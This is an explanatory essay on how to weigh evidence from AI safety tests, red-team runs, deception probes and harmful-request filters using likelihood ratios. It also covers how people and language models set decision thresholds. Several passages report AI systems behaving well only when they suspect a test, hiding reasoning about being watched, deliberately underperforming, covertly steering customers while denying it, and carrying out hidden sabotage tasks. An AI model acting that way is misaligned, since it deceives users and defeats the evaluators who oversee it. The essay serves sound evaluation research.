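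A much weaker test of a different kind could provide the remaining evidence. Suppose an examination of a model's internal activity flags 50% of dangerous systems, including half of those that recognise behavioural tests, and 10% of safe ones. A pass favours safety by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to 1, much less than a first behavioural pass. But after three behavioural passes, a fourth adds almost no evidence, while a pass on the internal examination raises the combined evidence for safety to about 35 to 1, which is enough to justify release.

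The same advantage exists when no system recognises the tests. Hays cites Hogarth's 1978 suggestion that a group may benefit from a member who is not the best observer but whose judgements are less correlated with the others'. With five indicators that each have a d′ of 1 and correlate at 0.5, adding a sixth of the same type helps only as much as adding an independent one with a d′ of 0.22. Adding an independent indicator with a d′ of 0.6 helps more than adding any number of the same type.

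Developers have several ways to look for evidence that does not depend on an artificial test fooling the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed, to put the new model in realistic situations. This is still a test of behaviour, but it gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

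Evidence from inside a model may help reveal what it would do if it did not suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity associated with fake or suspicious content inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, although the suppression could have had other effects too.

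Two kinds of evidence that seem different can share a cause. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how often OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about being graded or watched. In a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify records, this reasoning fell from 55% to 3% between a late stage of training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to 1%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being watched. In the second case, the two declines are not independent evidence of safety, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the case for release.

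## What controlled tests of AI systems can show

A test in which a model gives no harmful answers can be weak evidence of safety, even if the model cannot recognise the test and every prompt adds independent information. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how often a dangerous model would give harmful answers. Kaur works out this relationship for red-team evaluations. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report measured error rates for detectors of deception and harmful requests.

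### What a clean run is worth

Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model responds harmfully to a certain kind of prompt. If the model is dangerous, its harm rate is p. If it is acceptable, its harm rate is r·p, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, because halving the harm rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A dangerous model gets through n independent prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and an acceptable one with probability (1 − r·p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore

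Λ(clean run) = [(1 − p)/(1 − r·p)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial prompts, contains 520 prompts. If a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model fails on 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.073, which favours the acceptable rate by about 14 to 1. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which favours the acceptable rate by only 1.3 to 1. At the 0.1% rate, a dangerous model would get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

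For the regulator described earlier, with L = 100 and even prior odds, the threshold is 0.01. Setting the formula equal to the threshold and solving for n gives

n = ln[1/(L·O)] / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r·p)]

| Harm rate to be excluded | Prompts needed, all without harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts, enough only for the 1% rate.

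The number of prompts needed depends far more on how rare the harm is than on the stakes. At a harm rate of 1%, making a miss ten times as bad adds about 460 prompts, because n grows with the logarithm of L, whereas making the harm ten times rarer multiplies n by ten. In practice the two often go together, since a regulator who fears a catastrophe will probably also want to exclude a much lower harm rate.

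The number of prompts needed also depends on how close the two hypotheses are. To exclude a harm rate of 1%, the same regulator would need 459 prompts if an acceptable model never gave harmful answers, but about 4,560 if an acceptable model's rate were 0.9%. If a tester reports only the rate to be excluded, readers therefore can't tell how strong the evidence is.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice that conflicted with the user's request. An AI judge compared what each model told the user with the record of what it had done. The judge found no misleading reports in the 472 runs by Claude Opus 5 that it could classify, a sample about the size of AdvBench. By Kaur's formula, this result favours a deception rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 11 to 1. The real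 figure is somewhat lower, because the researchers built the tasks from only 257 originals, so the runs are not fully independent. The test could provoke deception, since the judge found it in 25% of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a rough limit on what a developer could run. Excluding a harm rate of 0.001% to the regulator's standard would take 921,028 prompts, so for harms that rare Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks. A tester can sometimes count a more common event instead, such as borderline answers, but a run with none puts an upper bound only on the rate of borderline answers, and someone still has to show how they relate to the serious harm.

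### When one failure outweighs a clean run

If a model gives exactly one harmful answer in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(one failure) = (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − r·p)]ⁿ⁻¹

The factor 1/r appears because a dangerous model is 1/r times as likely to fail on any given prompt. The rest is the likelihood ratio of passing the other n − 1. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the results are:

| Harm rate if dangerous | Clean run | One failure |
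|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for safety | 6.8 to 1 for safety |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for safety | 1.8 to 1 for safety |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for safety | 1.5 to 1 for danger |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for safety | 1.9 to 1 for danger |

A single failure in 520 answers can be evidence of safety, because a dangerous model with a harm rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers. When harm is so rare that neither a safe nor a dangerous model is likely to fail during the test, a clean run is only weak evidence of safety, but a failure favours danger by a factor of almost 1/r, where r is the safe model's harm rate divided by the dangerous model's.

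Kaur calculates that one failure and a clean run are equally strong evidence when the harm rate is about ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)], which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Below that rate, one failure is the stronger evidence. The threshold falls as the test grows, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

These ratios concern how often a model does harm. A regulator might instead want to know whether the model can do harm at all, for instance by giving working instructions for a weapon. Testers who reproduce such an answer have nearly settled that question. If their procedure would wrongly report success with probability ε, the likelihood ratio is 1/ε, while a run that produces no such answer has a ratio close to 1, however long it is. Kaur warns against comparing the ratios for the two questions, because this can make a single failure look many times more informative about the harm rate than it is.

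### Why attack success is the wrong measure

The same formula applies to skilled attackers who adapt their prompts as they go. Let q₁ be the probability that a whole campaign of attacks produces harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable model. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

In the earlier example, two attack procedures both succeed against 90% of dangerous models, but the first succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models and the second against 85%. One failed campaign with the first procedure favours safety by 9 to 1, as much as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark when p is 0.1%. Three failed campaigns favour it by 729 to 1, more than enough for the regulator who needed 9,204 prompts. One failure of the second procedure favours safety by only 1.5 to 1, and even five failures are weaker evidence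 than one failure of the first.

The unit of evidence here is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run another, testers must start again with a different operator and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

### Detectors with measured error rates

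Kaur's campaign rates are illustrative. Researchers have measured both error rates for some detectors, but usually for single statements, steps or requests rather than whole AI systems.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They placed AI agents in 14 simulated work scenarios and ran each scenario 50 times per agent. In half the runs, they also told the agent to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not requested. An AI judge identified the step at which the side task began. The researchers counted that step and all later ones as dangerous, and all other steps as safe. For the best of four probes on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the results were:

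| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of the steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.0% | 73 | 73 |
| 2% | 83.3% | 42 | 10.3 |
| 5% | 93.6% | 19 | 3.4 |

The last column divides each rise in the hit rate by the rise in the false-alarm rate, which approximates the slope of the ROC curve. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is sabotage and L is 100, so the threshold is about 10. Relaxing the cutoff from 1% to 2% is then barely worthwhile, and relaxing it to 5% is a mistake. The ratio for all flags doesn't show this, because the strongest flags keep that average at 19, above the threshold, even though the newly added flags are weak.

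A likelihood ratio measured on one model may not hold for another. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same type of probe caught about 75% of the dangerous steps taken by one Qwen model but only 3% of those taken by the smallest model in another family, Nemotron-3 Nano. The ratio therefore ranged from about 3 to 75. The researchers set each cutoff on the same safe steps they used to measure the false-alarm rate, so the rate on new steps could be higher.

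Zhang and colleagues tested a probe on 37 runs that contained a false claim to the user and 295 that did not. The area under the ROC curve was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe detected only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At a 2% rate it detected 56.8%. Because there were only 37 deceptive runs, the 95% interval around the 18.9% figure is wide, roughly 8% to 35%.

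Dividing 18.9% by 1% gives a rough ratio of 19. It is rough because the researchers counted hits per run but false alarms per turn, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns, each of which is another chance for a false alarm. If the researchers calculated the area under the curve over whole runs, an area of 0.979 means this cutoff flags at most 2.6% of honest runs. The ratio for a flagged run would then be between about 7 and 19.

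An error in setting a cutoff can make a test look much more reassuring than it is. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment in which a probe had caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. They found that the published code set the cutoff incorrectly. Correcting it reduced the hit rate to 73.2%, so the miss rate rose from 4% to 27%. The likelihood ratio of a flag fell only from 96 to 73, but the likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of honesty, fell from about 25 to less than 4.

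Filters for harmful requests are easier to test, since people can usually judge a request by reading it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests a filter called Qwen3Guard on 850 prompts, 44.4% of which earlier researchers had labelled harmful. At one cutoff, the filter wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless prompts, and 11.4% of the prompts it passed were harmful. This implies that it caught about 85% of the harmful prompts. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 17, and a pass is about 6 times as likely for a harmless prompt as for a harmful one, close to the test in the running example.

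Other filters do worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that two dedicated filters, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. General-purpose language models used as filters wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. At that false-alarm rate, a flag's likelihood ratio could not exceed about 3, even if the model caught every harmful item.

### When a score is not a probability

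Many detectors return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2 are dangerous. A decision-maker with a calibrated score can act on every case that scores above the action probability, 1/(1 + L). If the score is uncalibrated, that cutoff corresponds to a different probability and therefore to a different cost ratio.

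Messoudi and Mansar show how much a filter's performance can depend on its cutoff. They tested Qwen3Guard on 1,050 prompts, half of them attempts to slip malicious instructions to a model. It ranked attacks above harmless prompts very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.968, but its scores were far too low. When the researchers blocked everything that scored above 0.15, the filter caught only about 8% of attacks, and 47.8% of the prompts that got through were attacks. A lower cutoff on the same scores caught about 85% of attacks and wrongly blocked 7% of harmless prompts.

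Calibration varies with the task. For one commercial model, Jev, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 3 percentage points on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but 29 points on a task of judging whether documents were relevant. A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. A detector that gave every case a score equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones.

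Messoudi and Mansar compare three ways to choose a cutoff when a developer wants to limit the share of passed cases that are harmful. They call this limit a risk budget. The simplest method uses the budget itself as the cutoff, as if the score were a calibrated probability of harm. The second picks a cutoff that meets the budget on a set of labelled examples. The third and most careful also uses labelled examples, but accepts a cutoff only if so few harmful examples pass that the result would be unlikely if the true share were over budget. It allows a 10% chance of accepting a cutoff that breaks the budget.

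The tests covered six budgets on each of 47 combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 282 settings. Where the result could be measured, the simplest method exceeded the budget in 42.0% of settings, the method of matching the budget on examples in 51.7%, and the most careful method in 7.8%. Matching the budget exactly leaves no margin for chance, so that method failed about half the time. The most careful method found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of the 282 settings, where the developer would have to block everything.

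A strict budget also takes a lot of data. Even if no harmful case passes, the careful method needs at least 15 passed examples to certify a budget of 15%, 230 for 1% and 2,302 for 0.1%.

A risk budget limits the average danger among all the cases that pass, while minimizing expected cost means deciding whether each case is worth passing, so a method can meet the budget without minimizing expected cost. An action probability of 15% corresponds to a cost ratio of about 5.7, meaning that a missed harmful prompt costs about 5.7 times as much as a false alarm. Jev's scores were well calibrated on the harmful-prompt collection, so a simple cutoff of 0.15 should be close to the best one for that ratio. Per 1,000 prompts, this cutoff let through about 13 harmful ones and blocked 174 harmless ones, for a total cost of 248 if each false alarm costs 1. The careful method, which used most of the 15%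 budget, let through about 79 harmful prompts and blocked only 18 harmless ones, for a cost of 465. The simple cutoff is therefore much better for someone with this cost ratio, although Messoudi and Mansar call it unnecessarily restrictive here.

A score calibrated on one collection of prompts also becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. In the collection where Jev did well, 44.4% of prompts were harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful in real use and the likelihood ratios stayed the same, a prompt would need a score of about 0.993 to have a 15% probability of being harmful. A developer who kept the cutoff of 0.15 would block many harmless requests.

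### Measuring very low false-alarm rates

Testers need many safe cases to establish the very low false-alarm rates that rare dangers require. If a detector flags none of n safe cases, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 safe cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a quarter of its value takes about 61,000 safe cases.

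Most tests are far smaller. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for screening AI inputs and outputs. It used 300 harmless requests and 1,100 harmful ones, which came from the researchers, earlier datasets and an AI model. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful cases. But a filter that flagged none of the 300 harmless requests could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the test could not establish a likelihood ratio much above 95. *BELLS-O* also excluded borderline requests, which are presumably the hardest for filters to classify.

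A company with millions of users can collect enough ordinary requests to do better, although someone must check that they are harmless. For whole models, nobody can collect 3,000 independent frontier models and establish that all are safe, so claims of very low false-alarm rates must rest on assumptions about the distribution of scores or on arguments that do not depend on counting.

### Staged danger and real danger

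The hit rate is harder still to establish, because researchers have had to create most of their dangerous examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that no one yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model told to lie may be playing a role, and one trained to lie may have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without any idea of what its predator believes. Some prompts may change what the model believes, so that a supposed lie is sincere. A detector could catch all of these cases and miss a model that was deceiving people for its own ends, or catch that model and miss these cases.

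Detectors that work on one kind of staged lie can lose most of their value on another. Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on models they had told to lie. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance in mathematics, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they knew the truth. For the three detectors that did not read this reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest statements passed. At 0.50 the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. A detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

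Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better with new probes on eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' experiment. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.90 for five of the eight, but only 0.63 for the model that hid its mathematical ability. They suspect that this model did not always believe it had the hidden goal, in which case the probe was right in some of the cases counted as misses.

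The eighth model shows how much such labels matter. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a particular company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials with a false-alarm rate of 2%, a likelihood ratio of 47. The model behaved normally with customers on a free plan, and when it denied the same goal to them, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, a likelihood ratio of 1. The model may in effect have been telling the truth in that setting, but an auditor who tested only the free plan would have learned nothing about how it treated business customers.

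Test prompts can be unrepresentative too. Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the adversarial prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The adversarial prompts might resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts to compare them with. Without an argument linking test prompts to actual use, a test that finds no harm cannot establish an upper limit on how often a model will do harm after release.

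Most importantly, researchers have no confirmed population of dangerous AI systems to sample from. Cooney and colleagues built their 13 trained models from seven designs and two base models, so the models are not a random sample of dangerous systems. Even if they were, a test that caught all 13 could still have a hit rate as low as 79% across all dangerous systems.

A tester who cannot measure a probe's real hit rate can still calculate how low it could be before a decision would change. In the experiment, the probe had a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 step in 1,000 is again assumed to be sabotage and L = 100, a flag justifies action as long as the probe catches more than about 10% of real sabotage, far less than it caught in the experiment. What a pass justifies depends much more on the hit rate. Without the probe, letting a step proceed is justified only if L is below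 999. A pass raises that limit to about 3,700 if the hit rate on real sabotage is 73%, but to only about 1,200 if it is 20%.

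## Whether people and language models set thresholds as the rule says

Even when testers have measured a detector well, people often choose its threshold without calculating it. Psychologists have studied such choices since the mid-1950s, when they began attaching payoffs to the answers of people trying to detect faint signals. They varied how often the signal appeared and what each answer earned, and compared the threshold each person used with the best one. People usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism, meaning that people stay too close to the neutral threshold, not that they are cautious about danger.

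### Thresholds that move too little

In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, Healy and Kubovy (1977) showed 12 students five-digit numbers, each a person's height in tenths of a millimetre. The students had to decide whether the person was a man or a woman. The heights came from two overlapping bell curves and appeared in blocks of 40. Men's heights made up half of some blocks and a quarter of others. Before each block, the students read how many men and women it contained and had to type the figures back correctly. They saw the right answer after every response.

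If both errors are equally bad, the best likelihood-ratio threshold for answering "man" is 1 when half the heights are men's and 3 when a quarter are. The students' average thresholds were 1.26 and 1.65. The height cutoff depends on the logarithm of the threshold, and on that scale the students moved about a quarter of the required distance. A threshold of 1.65 would have been right if about 38% of the heights had been men's.

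Another 12 students had to decide whether they had seen each number before. Their threshold barely moved (1.36 and 1.35), although they too had typed in the correct base rates. Practice seemed to help in a second experiment, where students judging heights from two well-separated curves had thresholds of 1.12 and 1.88 by their last blocks, almost half the required shift.

People seem to respond even less to costs than to base rates. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. Some trials began with a message that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and others with a message that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The ideal likelihood-ratio threshold is the same in both cases. When the message favoured the left, the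 median cutoff moved 0.58 standard deviations for probabilities, where the ideal shift was 0.76. For rewards it moved only 0.19, where the ideal was 0.69. Results for the right were similar. Overall, people made about three-quarters of the ideal shift for probabilities and three-tenths for rewards.

The shortfall for probabilities depends on treating the message's figure of 75% as correct. The favoured side was actually correct on 66% of those trials, and for odds of about 2 to 1 the best shift would have been only about 0.48. But participants received no feedback after each trial, and their cutoffs did not change between the first and second halves of the experiment, so they had probably not noticed the difference. This problem does not affect the shortfall for rewards.

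### Competing explanations

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) describes several possible causes. People may treat base rates as closer to 50–50 than they are. They may value three points less than three times as much as one point, or want to be right even when another answer would earn more points on average. They may also learn slowly and stop adjusting their thresholds once their scores no longer seem to rise.

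Overconfidence may also explain why the cutoff moves too little. The required shift is inversely proportional to d′, so someone who thinks d′ is twice its true value will move the cutoff only half as far as they should.

At least two causes are probably at work, because none of these explanations fits both of Zheng and colleagues' results by itself. Distorted base rates cannot explain the weak response to rewards, because the messages about rewards did not concern probabilities. A wish to be right cannot explain why the cutoff shifted too little for probabilities, because every correct answer in those trials earned one point, so the most accurate cutoff also earned the most points on average. Overconfidence would shrink both shifts in the same proportion, but the shift for rewards was much smaller. The diminishing value of points could by itself explain the reward result only if three points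 felt about 1.4 times as good as one, which seems a very steep decline for such small amounts.

Dusoir (1975), in *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models*, reviewed the competing accounts of how people set thresholds and found none adequately supported. Researchers had tended to compare the accounts at levels of performance where the predictions hardly differed.

### How much a misplaced threshold costs

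People may also move their thresholds too little because they lose so little by it. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, argue that fairly large changes in a threshold usually make very little difference to the expected payoff. A graph of expected payoff against threshold is nearly flat around its peak.

In Healy and Kubovy's experiment, the students' d′ was about 1.2 when a quarter of the heights were men's. At that d′, they would have been right about 79% of the time with the best threshold of 3 and about 78% of the time with their actual threshold of 1.65. Few people would notice that difference in 40 trials.

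Departing from the best cutoff raises the total cost more when danger is rare and misses are costly. In the earlier example with d′ = 2, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and L = 100, the best cutoff was 2.15. A reviewer who moved only a quarter of the way there from the midpoint would use a cutoff of 1.29 and wrongly hold back about 10% of safe systems. The total cost per million systems would be about 123,000, compared with 72,000 with the best cutoff and 100,000 with no test.

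A reviewer who responded to base rates and costs as unevenly as Zheng and colleagues' participants would make the opposite mistake and set the cutoff too high. If the reviewer made three-quarters of the right adjustment for rarity and three-tenths of the right adjustment for costs, the cutoff would be 2.90, the hit rate would fall from 44% to 18%, and the total cost would be about 83,000. These figures extrapolate from ratios of 3 to 1 to ratios of 100 and 999 to 1, so they illustrate how the errors could combine but don't predict what reviewers would do. A reviewer who generally moves thresholds too little could therefore be either too strict or too lenient about rare dangers.

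### Neglecting the base rate

People gave the base rate too little weight in the height experiment, and in other experiments they almost ignored it. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Whatever a sketch contained, the odds that it described an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high for the first group. The second group's average answer was 50%, so the first group's should have been about 84%, but it was 55%.

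Participants used the base rate when they had no sketch. But when a sketch contained nothing to distinguish an engineer from a lawyer, the typical answer was 50% in both groups. A sketch like that has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the answers should have stayed at the base rate.

Healy and Kubovy point out that having information about the individual case can't be the whole reason people ignore the base rate. A height is also information about an individual, and their students still took some account of the base rate when given one.

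Medical training does not prevent the error. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys told 60 physicians and students at Harvard teaching hospitals that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The question did not give the hit rate, but even if the test catches every case, the answer is just under 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 answered 95%.

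The harm from this mistake depends on L. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at 95% will treat the patient if L is above about 0.05, while one who puts it at 2% will treat only if L is above about 50. Between those values they make opposite decisions, but above 50 both treat. Similarly, a reviewer of AI systems who made this mistake but feared misses enough would still make the right decision, at least about flagged systems.

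Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, replied that the format of such problems causes much of the error. They replaced percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that reflect the base rate. In the Harvard question, 1 person in 1,000 would have the disease and test positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people would test positive too, so the reader can see that about 1 positive result in 51 is correct. Across 15 problems, the share of answers reached by correct reasoning rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies.

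Later evidence supports the improvement from natural frequencies but suggests that most people still fail to solve such problems. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined results from 35 articles and estimated that 4% of people solve them when given percentages and 24% when given natural frequencies. A safety report could easily use natural frequencies, but its author would still need a base rate to convert into counts.

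### Physicians' thresholds

Questions like the Harvard one test only whether doctors can work out a probability. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (2015), Ebell, Locatelli and Senn studied how doctors act on a probability. They showed 200 clinicians descriptions of patients and varied the probability of disease at random. The clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. The researchers used these choices to estimate the probabilities at which doctors begin to test and begin to treat without testing.

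American physicians tested for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, when its probability was above 3.8% and treated it when the probability was above 76%. Swiss physicians tested above 0.7% and treated above 58%. The difference in testing thresholds could be due to chance, but the difference in treatment thresholds is harder to explain that way.

If no test were available, a treatment threshold of 76% would imply an L of about 0.3, meaning that missing a heart attack was less harmful than treating a healthy patient. The threshold makes more sense as the upper limit of a testing range. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas then give an estimate of L that depends on the test the doctors had in mind. The table gives this estimate for two simple cases: a free test whose miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, and a perfect test that has a cost.

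| Physicians and disease | Test above | Treat above | L if the test is free | L if the test is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, coronary | 3.8% | 76% | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Swiss, coronary | 0.7% | 58% | 10 | 60 |
| American, influenza | 4.5% | 55% | 4.2 | 10 |
| Swiss, influenza | 32% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The American coronary thresholds fit the formulas almost exactly if a missed case is 2.8 times as bad as needless treatment and the test is free, catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If those doctors thought a missed case was 100 times as bad, they should have tested above 0.11% and treated above 8.3%. So either they consider a missed case only a few times as bad as needless treatment, or they do not act on the values they hold, and we can't tell which from their thresholds.

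On both assumptions, the American physicians' cost ratio is higher for influenza than for coronary disease. This order may be right even though it looks backwards, because L is a ratio and treating someone needlessly for a heart attack is far more burdensome than giving them a needless course of influenza drugs. The Swiss physicians' ratios have the opposite order. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the two health systems may explain the different thresholds.

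### Language models

Developers increasingly use language models to judge requests and other models' behaviour, so it matters whether models take error costs into account. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 fields, including finance, medicine and equipment failure. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning any decision. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and the costs of both errors, and asked for a probability and an action.

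The researchers kept the evidence for each case the same and varied the costs and the wording. They used five pairs of costs, with L ranging from 0.1 to 10, and eight ways of describing the decision, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. In one example, unnecessary academic support cost 100 and failing to help a student who then dropped out cost 1,000. L is therefore 10, and the model should offer support if it estimates at least a 9.1% chance that the student will drop out.

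When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still made errors in 15% to 50% of cases.

The models' probabilities also changed when the costs appeared, by much more than random variation would explain. They should not have changed, because costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out. A model that raised its estimate because a miss would have a high cost, and then also used a lower threshold, would be counting the cost twice.

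Another experiment by Yamin and colleagues suggests that models often failed to use both costs, though the researchers did not count how often this happened. They removed one or both costs from half the cases and added irrelevant details, such as how long the intervention would take. The models had to report which costs were missing, if any. When answering without written reasoning, they were right in only 11% to 43% of cases. They would have scored 50% by always answering that nothing was missing.

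Training helped a great deal. The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples) to keep their original probabilities and choose the action with the lower expected cost. After that, three of the larger models, using written reasoning, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. The improvement carried over well to new fields, but less so to new kinds of wording. When training left out an entire type of description, three of the models did worse than their original versions did with written reasoning.

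After separate training on the cases with missing costs, one model identified what was missing 85% of the time, and the other five did so at least 93% of the time. These models still often chose the wrong action when both costs were present. The researchers therefore used them only to check for missing information, and passed complete cases to the models trained to decide. For five of the six, this combination gave the right result in 88% to 99% of cases.

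However, Yamin and colleagues trained each model to act consistently with its own probability, whether or not that probability was accurate. A model that put the danger at 1% when it was really 30% could still score perfectly. The researchers also did not vary the base rate, so the results do not show whether models adjust to it.

The results may not apply to the best current models either. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which frontier models were fairly coherent, although their actions sometimes diverged from their stated beliefs. But even a coherent model might do poorly when the stakes are extreme. The small models' direct answers tended to be coarse, round probabilities. With L = 10,000 the action probability is about 0.01%, and a model that rounds to the nearest percent cannot report whether a danger's probability is above or below that.

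### Rare decisions by institutions

A regulator deciding whether to block a powerful AI model faces a different task from any of these. The experiments gave people or models the relevant probabilities and costs, which are in dispute for AI. The ratios were mostly between 3 and 10 to 1, while a regulator may face ratios of thousands to one. The students judging heights improved over hundreds of trials in which they immediately learned the right answer. A regulator may judge only a few frontier models a year and never learn whether one it blocked was dangerous.

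Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that expected cost is the right standard even for a decision made only once, because a person applies any strategy repeatedly, even if the circumstances differ each time. Some people doubt this, and Winterfeldt and Edwards call their doubt "an antique fallacy". Their argument supports using the rule for single decisions but is not evidence that anyone follows it. Psychologists need many choices made under similar conditions to estimate a threshold, so they cannot estimate one for an institution that has made only one such choice.

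Unlike the participants, institutions can also calculate a threshold instead of relying on intuition, and write it down before the test results arrive. They can combine several people's independent judgements too, but if everyone on the committee tends to move thresholds too little, combining their judgements would not correct this.

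## What detectors do in everyday use

An institution can calculate a threshold before any results arrive, but many that run detectors every day have never done so. Swets and colleagues describe two examples, blood screening and aircraft inspection, where either a false alarm or a miss can do serious harm.

### Blood tests and cracked wings

Common screening tests for HIV measure the optical density of a blood sample, and each manufacturer chose the density that counts as positive. American regulators approved the tests, but Swets and colleagues knew of no published reason for any of the cutoffs. Three widely used tests performed as follows:

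| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood-ratio threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 17% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 92% | 5% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 79% | 12% | 1.15 |

Tests 1 and 2 were equally accurate by area under the ROC curve (0.97 for both). But test 1 wrongly flagged more than three times as many healthy people as test 2 and caught only 3 more of every 100 infected people.

The cutoffs stayed the same for groups with very different base rates. About 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors had the virus, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 3,300 for the donors and 1.2 for the clinic visitors. Test 2's threshold was therefore almost exactly right for the clinics but nearly 2,800 times too low for the donors. A positive result would be correct 94% of the time at a clinic and 0.5% of the time among low-risk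 donors.

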